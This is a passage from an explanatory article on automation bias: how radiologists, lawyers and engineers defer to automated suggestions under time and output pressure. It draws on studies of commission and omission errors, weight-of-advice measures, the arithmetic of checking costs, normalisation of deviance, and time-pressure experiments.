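# Deference to automated suggestions under time pressure in medicine, law and engineering

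## What deferring to an automated suggestion means

Deference to an automated suggestion means accepting a machine's suggestion, such as a diagnosis, a legal draft or a design, without checking it well enough to find out whether it is wrong. Much of the early research on this habit concerned plant operators and airline pilots. Such deference is now common in medicine, law and engineering, where software produces work that looks finished and a qualified person has to sign it.

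A radiologist with thirty more scans waiting opens a chest scan and finds a complete automated report listing clear lungs, a normal-sized heart and no fracture. Five hours before a lawyer's brief is due, a drafting program returns eighteen pages with a case cited for every point. An engineer arrives at work to find forty code changes that a programming assistant wrote overnight. The changes all pass the automated tests, and her colleagues cannot continue working until she approves them. Each of these people could sign the next item within a minute, and each may be held legally responsible for doing so.

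The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to reviewer. The clinician accepts, rejects or revises an automated diagnosis or patient message instead of writing one. The hope is to combine the machine's efficiency with human judgement. That works only if people review well and consistently, and AHRQ doubts that they always do.

### From control rooms to cockpits

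*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants, is the best-known account of why reviewing a machine is hard. A designer who considers human operators unreliable automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. People who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to build one. Watching is also hard, and Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which little happened.

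The company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that the computer is doing the job properly, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Only some of Bainbridge's points about process operators apply to desk work. A chemical process can drift out of control while the operator thinks, whereas a lawyer has time to look up every case in a brief. The half-hour limit on attention also does not obviously apply to someone who reads a fresh document every few minutes. The problem of the missing picture does apply, because a radiologist who starts from a finished report has not yet made the search that would have told her what to doubt. So does the tendency to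 settle for "acceptable". An engineer short of time asks whether the code looks reasonable, which is a much easier question than whether it is right. Bainbridge also mentioned that operators were classically made to keep a log of the readings to stop their attention wandering, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can also sign a document without noticing what it says.

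Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials, fly scenarios where the automation could mislead them. They used the term automation bias for errors that arise when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people follow the cue instead of checking for themselves. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse, and defined misuse as over-reliance.

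### The errors and their names

Most writers now use "automation bias" to mean the tendency to follow automated output and discount information that contradicts it. For example, a radiologist notices a faint shadow, reads "clear" in the automated draft report, and decides that the shadow is nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that generated text makes this bias more likely, because fluent prose can convey more confidence than the content deserves. This is plausible, but none of the studies in the review tested it directly.

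A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when the lawyer files a brief that relies on a case the program invented. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the engineer overlooks a security hole because the scanner raised no warning. Unlike a commission error, an omission error leaves nothing on the page for a reviewer to check.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both errors in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous item on the list of medicines. Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous item in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%. In other scenarios, the researchers set the software to give no alert for the dangerous item and to warn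 against a safe one. The students then missed the danger 77.8% of the time and withheld the safe medicine 64.3% of the time, against 7.4% without alerts. This shows that software that fails to flag a danger can leave people worse off than having no software. But the figures are a poor guide to how often hospital doctors err, because the participants were students in a simulation and the false warning may itself have drawn their attention away from the real danger.

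Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. For example, an engineer stops opening the files after an automated tool has made three hundred sound code changes. Automation bias refers instead to what a person does with the system's output. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears in both experts and novices when other tasks compete for their attention.

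Lyell and colleagues mention earlier studies in which some people made commission errors even after viewing all the information they needed, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". A log showing that the lawyer opened every cited case is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the lawyer checked them.

Overreliance is following automated suggestions when they are wrong. Underreliance is ignoring them when they are right, as when a doctor who has dismissed twenty pointless drug warnings also dismisses the twenty-first, which is correct. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats reliance as appropriate only when a person avoids both. Rejecting every suggestion doesn't meet that standard, because the reviewer avoids overreliance but loses the benefit of the correct suggestions.

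### When following the machine is reasonable

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that shows why relying on an automated aid can be sensible and still lead to errors. Eighty undergraduates worked through 100 events on a simple flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the other half had only the gauges and the map. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate.

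Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped so much on the other 88 events. Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain their errors, since they guessed that it was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

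By that measure, relying on the aid was a good policy. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) found a similar balance in *Automation bias*, their review of clinical decision support. Most research shows better performance with the software, but the new errors it introduces often go unrecognised. Counting correct answers also gives every event equal weight, whereas professions do not, since one missed tumour does more harm than a great many well-phrased normal reports can offset.

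So we cannot tell from the quality of the overall record whether a person was at fault in a given case. Following a suggestion is a fault only when the person should have checked it and could have. People should check a suggestion when catching errors is their job, or when a mistake would do real harm and the suggestion has a real chance of being wrong. They can check it when they have the information, the competence and the time. A structural engineer can reasonably rely on a calculator's multiplication without reworking it by hand, since the chance of error is negligible. A radiologist cannot recompute a measurement that software derives from thousands of image points, but she can ask whether it fits the rest of the scan. The lawyer who still has five hours left at seven in the evening has no such excuse for never looking up a cited case. Lyell's students had little excuse either, because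 the researchers had told them to double-check the alerts and each alert gave direct access to a reliable drug reference.

By this test, whether a person deferred depends on what they did, regardless of whether the suggestion was right. An engineer who approves forty changes without reading them has deferred forty times, even if all forty are sound. An engineer who studies a change properly and still misses a subtle flaw has made a mistake but has not deferred.

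### Two ways to measure the pull of advice

Researchers who want to know how strongly a suggestion moves people usually ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again. For numerical answers they compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an engineer expects a repair to take 20 days, the software proposes 60, and she settles on 40. She has moved 20 of the 40 days between her estimate and the software's, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full. If the advice matches her first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

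For comparison, people who receive estimates from other people typically move about 30% of the way. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, participants moved 38% of the way towards the recommendation of an enterprise AI system. When they saw a second recommendation as well, from a personal AI, a statistical fit put 0.37 of the weight on the enterprise system, 0.28 on the personal one and 0.35 on the participant's own forecast. Neither system dominated, but together they carried nearly two-thirds of the answer. (The fitted weights and the 38% are not strictly comparable, because the fitting method gives more influence to rounds in which forecast and advice lay far apart.)

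The weight of advice does not measure whether the advice was good. If the repair takes 60 days, the engineer at 0.5 should have moved further toward the software's estimate; if it takes 20, the software's advice made a correct estimate worse. An average weight can also hide differences between people. The mean is 0.5 when ten people each move halfway, and also when five keep their own estimates and five adopt the machine's.

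A closer measure of the harm is the number of negative consultations, which are cases in which a person has the right answer, sees a wrong suggestion, and changes to a wrong answer. An ordinary count of errors made with faulty advice also includes cases that the person would have got wrong alone, because the case was hard or they lacked the knowledge. A correct first answer rules out that explanation, but it does not fully rule out chance, since people sometimes change their minds on a second look without any advice. A careful experiment therefore includes a group who get only the second look.

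*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of software for planning radiotherapy, cites a study in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision for a computer's wrong one in 6% of cases. Other studies report only the net change in accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a radiography experiment, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback. It fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback, and by 9.6 points among students. A net fall understates how often people abandoned a correct answer, because any switches from wrong to right offset some of the switches from right to wrong.

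Both measures depend on a first answer, so they suit judgement-first work, in which the person forms a view before seeing the suggestion. The radiologist, the lawyer and the engineer all do advice-first work, in which they see the draft before forming a view, so nobody can say afterwards what they would have concluded alone. For such work, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong suggestions that a reviewer detects, is more useful. Calculating it requires knowing which suggestions were wrong, and one way to ensure this is to plant a few known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real work.

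### Too little time, or too much work

People defer more readily when they are short of time, which can happen in two ways. Time pressure is having too little time for a single decision, as when a lawyer has a midnight deadline or an experimenter puts a countdown on a screen. Throughput pressure is having too many decisions to make in the working day because of caseloads, billing targets and review queues. AHRQ also lists time pressure and high workload separately among the conditions that favour automation bias.

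The time and effort needed to find out whether a suggestion is right links the two. If the engineer needs ten minutes to check one code change properly, forty changes take six hours and forty minutes, which just fits into a day if she does almost nothing else. Sixty take ten hours. No single change has a deadline, so she can spend an hour on one that worries her, but she then has an hour less for the others.

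This makes throughput pressure the harder of the two to judge from outside. When a lawyer has four minutes to check thirty citations, anyone can see that the check was not feasible. When one of the engineer's sixty changes brings down a system, an investigator sees only that change and the ten minutes the engineer could have spent checking it. She had time to check any one of the changes that carefully, but not all sixty.

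## Why checking is dropped when output targets rise

The engineer with sixty code changes makes the same small decision sixty times: read this one properly, or glance at it and approve. Even if she is conscientious and has no special faith in the software, she will skip many of the checks. Each one costs her minutes now, and it saves her something only when the suggestion is wrong and she would otherwise have missed the mistake. A check pays the reviewer if

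chance of error × gain in catch rate × loss the reviewer bears > checking time × value of that time

The gain in catch rate is the share of errors a reviewer catches with a full check minus the share she catches with a glance. The loss is the harm to her personally when she misses an error, whether through rework, embarrassment, discipline or guilt.

### What a check is worth to the reviewer

Suppose, as an invented example, that 4% of suggestions are wrong. A full check takes six minutes and catches 90% of the wrong ones, while a glance takes one minute and catches 20%. The five extra minutes then catch an additional error in 2.8% of items (0.04 × 0.7), or about one item in 36. A reviewer therefore spends about three extra hours for each additional error she catches, so full checks save her time only if a missed error would take up more than three hours of it.

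An output target makes it harder to spare time for checking. On a quiet afternoon, a radiologist loses almost nothing by spending five minutes on a check. When she has a quota and a queue of scans, those minutes come out of her lunch or leave her with a recorded shortfall. If each minute now matters three times as much to her, a missed error has to be three times as bad for her before the check is worth making.

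Software that drafts the work adds to the problem, because it shortens the writing but may not shorten the checking. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that plausible scientific papers have become easy to produce, but each reader who wants to know whether one is reliable still has to work through the argument. An employer may raise targets to match the faster drafting, as when a firm buys a coding assistant and tells its engineers to double their output. AHRQ notes that hospitals often bring in AI tools to lighten clinicians' workload, but clinicians may have to review less carefully to get that benefit.

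If a more reliable tool gets only 1% of its suggestions wrong, five extra minutes of checking per item will catch an error about once in 143 items, and the threshold for checking rises from three hours to twelve. The higher threshold is partly justified, but each remaining error can do as much harm as before.

Most of that harm falls on other people. If the patient bears nine-tenths of the harm from a missed error and the radiologist one-tenth, checking is worthwhile for the radiologist only if the error would do at least thirty hours' worth of harm in total, even though three hours' worth is enough to make it worthwhile for the two of them together.

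Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict formally in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*. The worker in their model is rational, knows how good the AI is and has no bias towards it. She can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In their illustrative example, she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Succeeding instead of failing is worth 14 units to her and 26 to her institution, which gives her effort only 30% of the weight she does.

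Suppose a task takes an employee 3 units of effort and she is poor at spotting the AI's mistakes. If she delegates it without checking, she loses 1.4 units through lower accuracy (14 × 0.10) but saves 3 units of effort, so she gains 1.6. Her employer loses 2.6 units (26 × 0.10) and recovers only 0.9 units of the saved effort, so it ends up 1.7 worse off.

Improving an AI tool can lower the success rate of the person using it. If a task takes the same worker 1 unit of effort and the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating would lose her 1.4 units to save 1, so she does the work herself. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses her only 0.7, so she hands the task over and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%. The change is abrupt because in the model she delegates either everything or nothing, and a small shift in the figures can move her from one to the other. When Huang and colleagues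 added a time limit to the model, some workers who would have done the task by hand no longer could, and they delegated it unchecked.

These results show that harmful deference can occur without laziness or bias, but not how common it is, because Huang and colleagues chose the numbers.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for accuracy or when the AI's explanation was easier to check. Explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes, where reading them saved more effort, but not on easy ones.

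An earlier study by Lyell and colleagues limits this account. Automation bias did not increase when medical students were given longer case histories or interrupted partway through a prescription. However, the study used only nine invented patients, and a student who spent an extra minute on one kept nobody waiting, so it did not reproduce the pressure of a real caseload.

### When finding a mistake makes more work

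The inequality leaves out the effort of correcting a suggestion, which usually falls to the reviewer who rejects it. Agreeing takes one click, but a radiologist who disagrees must dictate her own report, a lawyer must find another case to support the point, and an engineer must write up her objection and wait for a new version. Huang and colleagues include this effort in their model by subtracting the effort of redoing the task from the benefit of catching the error.

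Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested its effect on 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure above each table gave the emissions for a particular year and category "according to the AI", and the participant had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control which were wrong and in what way.

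The researchers varied three things independently, which made eight groups. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, and the other half only had to reject it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which contained a wrong figure.

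People who had to supply the right value rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out, with accuracy at 68% in this group and 66% in the other, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to choose less work as weak.

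The experiment supports the claim that people shift towards the other answer when one answer requires extra work, but not the broader claim that effort makes reviewers worse. Whether this shift does harm depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and in medicine, law and engineering a miss is usually far more serious than a false alarm.

The bonus made no difference, which seems to contradict the maze studies, but it was small. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect about seven and a half pence on top of a £1.95 fee. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may already have been doing their best. Participants corrected 82% of figures with a garbled digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that broke a rule for valid figures. More effort is of little use to someone who cannot recognise the mistake, so the gain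 in catch rate in the inequality stays small even with a bonus or a longer deadline.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than money. Among people who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who viewed AI favourably accepted more of the wrong figures than sceptics did. Whether the first few figures were good or bad had no lasting effect, although ten tables are too few to show how months of accurate figures would affect a reviewer.

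The participants were paid volunteers with no quota to meet, and more than half of the scored figures were wrong, a far higher rate than anyone would tolerate in a hospital. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) studied a task closer to professional work, in which specialists labelled medical terms in clinical notes. Suggested labels made them faster overall, but when a suggestion was wrong, they took about five seconds longer than colleagues who worked without suggestions. Per-item targets therefore penalise reviewers for catching errors, because those are the items that put them behind.

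Specialists working with suggestions also overlooked more of what the software had left out. They typically found 31% of the compound terms it had not suggested, compared with 64% for those working without suggestions. These misses were omission errors, and a faster pace leaves less time to look beyond the list.

### A day at 100 items and a day at 200

The invented figures from earlier also show how a target affects a whole day's work. The reviewer has 480 minutes. She must at least glance at every item before signing it, and she uses the remaining time for full checks, which take five extra minutes per item.

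| Items per day | Full checks | Glances | Wrong suggestions | Errors that pass | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 90% |
| 100 | 76 | 24 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 73% |
| 200 | 56 | 144 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 40% |

At 100 items, glancing at all of them takes 100 minutes, which leaves 380 minutes, enough for 76 full checks. On average, she misses 0.3 errors in the fully checked items (76 × 0.04 × 0.1) and about 0.8 in the 24 she only glances at (24 × 0.04 × 0.8). At 200 items, she has time for only 56 full checks, and nearly all the errors she misses are among the 144 items she only glances at. Doubling her output therefore leads to about four and a half times as many missed errors.

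She works every minute of both days and has not become careless. She is using her time sensibly, because if she fully checked 80 of the 200 items and signed the other 120 unseen, about 5.1 errors would pass instead of 4.8.

Beyond 80 items a day, each additional item she signs adds 0.0376 missed errors on average, almost as many as the 0.04 it would add if she signed it without looking. She does glance at the new item, but the minute this takes comes out of a full check on another one. Her signature is the same whether she checked an item fully or only glanced at it.

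A manager could easily miss the change. The share of signed items that are correct falls from 98.9% to 97.6%, which looks minor on a monthly chart when output has doubled. The number of people harmed grows four and a half times, but it may not appear on the chart.

The example assumes that the reviewer picks items for full checks at random, but she would catch more errors by picking the riskier ones. It also assumes that she is as attentive at her hundredth glance as at her first. Her attention would probably decline, and she would then catch fewer errors.

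### How skipping becomes normal

A reviewer who skips checks also learns from the results, and usually nothing bad happens. At a 4% error rate, there is a 44% chance that twenty unchecked acceptances contain no error (0.96^20). If only one wrong suggestion in ten leads to harm that she hears about, there is a 92% chance that she hears of none from those twenty. She also hears about harm late. A tumour missed in March may come to light the following winter, after she has signed thousands more reports.

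The standard account of how experts drift in this way comes from *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996), a sociological study of the US space agency, NASA. The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after the rubber O-rings sealing its booster rocket joints failed. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people in an organisation come to accept departures from its own standards as ordinary. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules, but she found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. Engineers had found problems with the O-rings after earlier flights and applied fixes. The shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came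 to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

In *System Effects*, a later chapter that also covers the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, Vaughan explained why the engineers did not recognize the warnings at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and the engineers concluded they had solved the problem. Others were weak, because they arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them again. Others were so frequent that the engineers came to see the damage as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

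Reviewers can notice an error in an automated suggestion without treating it as a sign of other errors. A lawyer catches one invented case, finds that the next fifty citations are accurate, and decides that the new version of the program has fixed the fault. A radiologist dismisses a strange error because the patient had unusual anatomy. An engineer corrects the same small mistake in every batch of code and stops wondering what else the assistant gets wrong.

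Vaughan attributed the disasters to more than schedule pressure. NASA halted flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule left no room for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the vehicle seemed to be tolerating. Vaughan calls the outlook behind this a culture of production. A formal review before each launch was meant to challenge the engineers' assessments, but the senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their information and ended up ratifying what the teams had already accepted. A law partner who relies on an associate's word when countersigning the associate's brief is in the same position.

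A desk reviewer who signs reports without checking them gets nothing back to examine, so her record is clean mostly because she hasn't looked for errors. NASA's engineers had better feedback because they could examine the shuttle after each flight and see what had gone wrong, even if they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Colleagues then pass the habit on. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, an interview study of hospital staff, one interviewee described a clinician who had come from elsewhere and found the process for requesting blood for transfusion oddly loose. The clinician said that after a while you accept that this is how things work here. A new radiologist who sees the rest of the department clear 100 scans a day will probably conclude that a competent radiologist clears 100.

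A higher output target can lead a team to check less without anyone ordering it. Suppose each member of a team fully checks 80 items a day, and a few discover that they can reach 100 by only glancing at a quarter of them. The team's average rises, and at the next review the manager sets the target at 100, perhaps sincerely believing that the software made the team faster. Anyone who still checks every item fully now falls short of the target.

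*Is it safe to conduct interventional research?*, which draws on work by the patient-safety researcher René Amalberti, describes a similar drift in clinical care. Small departures from written procedure occur everywhere, and team leaders often see them as efficient. When staff have too little time to meet demanding productivity goals, the departures grow more frequent and become accepted workarounds. At first staff know they are falling short, and they may return to the old standard if the pressure eases. If the pressure lasts, the workarounds become entrenched, and even habits formed under a short time limit can persist after the limit is removed. *Adverse Moral Selection* cites an account of the later stage in healthcare, in which serious departures continue for years until people no longer see them as wrong. These departures are rarely malicious and typically occur under performance pressure.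 By then the organisation may not know that anything needs correcting. *Why digital health fails silently* argues that workarounds hide the weakness that made them necessary, because they keep the work moving.

This evidence describes the drift but does not measure it, and it concerns clinical practice in general more than automated suggestions. The claim that higher quotas, billing targets or thinner staffing lead to fewer checks therefore rests mainly on arithmetic, experiments about effort and reward, and the shuttle history. There is good reason to expect fewer checks, but it is uncertain how many fewer a hospital or law firm would do if it raised a target by 10%.

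### When deferring gives fewer errors

There is a good argument for deferring to a tool that is better than a hurried reviewer, since she may do more damage by interfering than by signing. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that where an AI clearly outperforms people, blind reliance is likely to do about as well as careful use of its explanations. The results from Lyell's students also support this. If their miss rates held steady, the software could fail to flag up to about 59% of the dangers and the students would still miss fewer than they did alone, leaving aside the harm from false warnings.

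When a person is choosing between doing a task herself and accepting a tool's answer unchecked, accepting it reduces errors if the tool is wrong less often than she would be on that kind of case in the time she has.

A reviewer usually faces a different choice, because the suggestion is already in front of her and she must decide whether to overrule it. Signing everything then gives fewer errors than reviewing if

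chance of error × catch rate × chance her correction is right < chance the suggestion is right × rate at which she wrongly overrules sound suggestions

In the invented example, a glance catches 20% of the 4% of suggestions that are wrong, or 0.8% of all items. Even if she corrects all of these perfectly, she does net harm if she spoils more than one sound suggestion in 120. With a full check, she does net harm only if she spoils more than one in 27. In Beck's study, the group that raised fewer false alarms did no worse overall despite missing more errors, which shows that false alarms also reduce overall performance.

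The condition can easily fail. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one clinician from a set of chest X-ray readings, counting a case as a success only if the reader matched the experts on all 14 findings. Working alone, the clinician succeeded in 17 of 38 cases (44.7%) and the AI in 14 (36.8%). With the AI's help, the clinician took about a third less time and succeeded in 15 (39.5%). Chance could explain the clinician's drop from 17 to 15, but anyone looking only at the time saved would have judged the tool a success.

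Both conditions also count all errors equally, so a tool that makes fewer errors can still be the worse choice if its errors do more harm. The relevant error rate is the one for the cases at hand, which may be much higher than the average a vendor advertises. Where the condition does hold, the employer would do better to say openly that nobody reviews those items than to collect signatures that imply a review.

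The argument also rests on the assumption that the reviewer has to hurry. If she has one minute, she should probably leave the suggestion alone. But in the invented example, she has one minute instead of six because someone set the target at 200. Signing 80 items unread lets through 3.2 errors, while checking them properly lets through 0.3.

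## What experiments show about time pressure and reliance

We can predict from the arithmetic that a reviewer with less time will check less, but not how much less or how much worse her decisions will get. Both depend on what people do when they hurry. Researchers have studied this by giving people a task, an automated aid and either plenty of time or very little. Their results conflict. In some experiments, hurried people followed the aid more and did better as a result. In others, they did worse, or followed it hardly more than people with plenty of time.

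### When hurrying improves the result

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people search for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a diagnostic aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable but worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

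Time pressure may improve people's performance by making them more likely to follow a reliable automated aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, a follow-up study, describes an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and scored lower than the aid would have alone. Those under time pressure complied with the aid and did at least as well as it would have alone. Rice and colleagues therefore suggested time pressure as a possible remedy for people who underuse good automation. In the follow-up, however, time pressure helped only when the target was hard to find, presumably because people can spot an easy target themselves and gain little by deferring to the aid.

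Later work on luggage screening found no benefit from time pressure. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. Some people worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and others had an unreliable one. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, time pressure harmed performance whether or not people had an aid. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure harmed only the people working alone. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

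A simple calculation shows how both sets of results can be right. Suppose a person adopts the aid's answer outright in some cases and goes by her own inspection in the rest. Then

accuracy = share adopted × aid's accuracy + (1 − share adopted) × accuracy of her own inspections

Hurrying makes an inspector's own inspections less accurate, and it may also lead her to accept more of the automated aid's answers. The figures in the table are invented. They assume that her own inspections are 80% accurate when she has time and 70% accurate when she hurries.

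| Aid's accuracy | Has time, adopts 30% | Hurries, adopts 80% | Hurries, still adopts 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84.5% | 90% | 77.5% |
| 60% | 74% | 62% | 67% |

With the better aid, hurrying raises her accuracy if she starts adopting most of its answers, as in the drone task. If she keeps adopting only 30% of them, hurrying lowers her accuracy, which is one possible explanation for the first luggage result. Her accuracy stays the same if she adopts about 58%. With the poor aid, hurrying lowers her accuracy in either case, and it falls further if she defers more.

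The calculation assumes that she is no more likely to overrule the aid when it is wrong than when it is right. If so, her accuracy with the aid lies between its accuracy and her accuracy without it, so she cannot beat an aid that is more accurate than she is alone. To beat it, she has to pick the right cases to overrule, and someone with 4.5 seconds has little basis for choosing them.

An aid that is usually right can also be less accurate than the person using it. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested 45 novices who had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. Participants briefly saw the whole image, then uncovered it piece by piece with a mouse so the researchers could measure how much they searched. The aid was right 85% of the time, but people did worse with it than without it. Participants with 5 seconds were worse at detecting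 threats than those with 10, and they uncovered less of the safe bags before deciding.

The aid was right 85% of the time overall, but its "no threat" answers were much more reliable than its "threat" answers. In each block of 60 bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife, it raised eight false alarms and missed one threat. Its "no threat" was right 22 times out of 23, and its "threat" 29 times out of 37. A screener with time for only a few checks would find far more of the aid's errors by checking the warnings, although the one missed threat would do the most harm at an airport. The experiment was also biased towards misses because a bag counted as safe if the participant did not answer in time, whereas a scan that a radiologist has not read stays in the queue.

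In a later study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey asked people to look for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made unaided people worse at telling whether a target was there, but it did not measurably worsen the performance of people with a highly reliable aid. The aided group still did worse than the aid alone, however much time they had. People searched less of the image when they were short of time. They also searched less when they had the aid, and Rieger and Manzey interpreted this as a sign that they were following it without checking thoroughly.

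### Which answer is already in place

Accuracy measures deference only indirectly, because it depends on both the quality of the advice and people's willingness to follow it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) measured that willingness more directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They gave online volunteers logic puzzles, each showing a sick alien's symptoms and the rules for treating it. Participants chose one medicine per puzzle, earning a full mark for the best choice and half a mark for a second-best one.

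The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that matched the participant's final answer. To create time pressure, they put two timers on the screen. One counted down the whole shift. The other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero, but participants could keep working after that.

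In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the timers. The table leaves out a group that received a random mix of the three kinds of help.

| Kind of help | Timers | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| No advice | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice first | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
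| Judgement first | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Judgement first | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points under time pressure when participants saw the advice before making their own judgement, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.008). It rose by 8 points when they made their judgement first, which Swaroop and colleagues describe as marginal.

Under time pressure, the advice-first group's score fell by only 3 points, even though overreliance rose by 18 points. Poor recommendations made up 40% of the total, so the rise affected only about 7 puzzles in 100, and in about half of those the AI's answer still earned half a mark. People without advice lost 15 points when they hurried. A manager who looked only at scores could fairly conclude that the AI had made the team more resistant to pressure, and would not see that people were agreeing with more of its mistakes.

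Some of the extra agreement may have little to do with deference. A hurried participant might work through a puzzle, settle on the second-best medicine and then see that the AI chose it too. That answer counts as overreliance even though the advice didn't change it. Some such cases are likely, because people without advice made many more mistakes when timed. Counting only negative consultations, in which someone changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing advice, would exclude these cases, but the advice-first group gave no answer before seeing the advice.

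Time pressure can also reduce reliance. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and colleagues had people answer a problem themselves, then reconsider after seeing an AI's advice, and shortened each stage separately. Giving people less time before their first answer did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, but giving them less time to reconsider usually lowered it.

These results fit together if hurrying favours whichever answer is already in place. Someone with only a few seconds to reconsider will probably keep the answer they have committed to, or the AI's answer if they started with that on the screen. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one meets. People normally adjust away from the anchor, but they adjust less when they have to stop early. This explanation does not fit every result. *Stuck on Suggestions*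 (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which less time made people stay closer to an AI's predictions of students' performance, but also a study of shoppers' price judgements in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring.

The advice-first experiments most closely resemble the work of radiologists, lawyers and engineers, and they suggest that people defer more when time is short.

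### Habits that outlast the timer

The smaller of Swaroop's two experiments produced a weaker result. Its 159 participants each worked four five-minute shifts, with timers on in alternate shifts. In the advice-first group, overreliance was 51% without the timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

When the researchers looked at the shifts one by one, they found that people changed after their first timed shift. They had learnt to do the puzzles quickly, and they kept up the pace when the timers went away. The two experiments show how large this carry-over was. Advice-first participants who never saw a timer spent 76 seconds on each puzzle, whereas those who had timers in alternate shifts spent only 48 seconds even when the timers were off. (The comparison is rough, because the shifts differed in length and the participants were different people.)

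Experiments that test the same people with and without a time limit may therefore understate the limit's effect, because some people still hurry when there is no limit. The 4.5-second luggage experiments and the pathology experiment described below both used this design.

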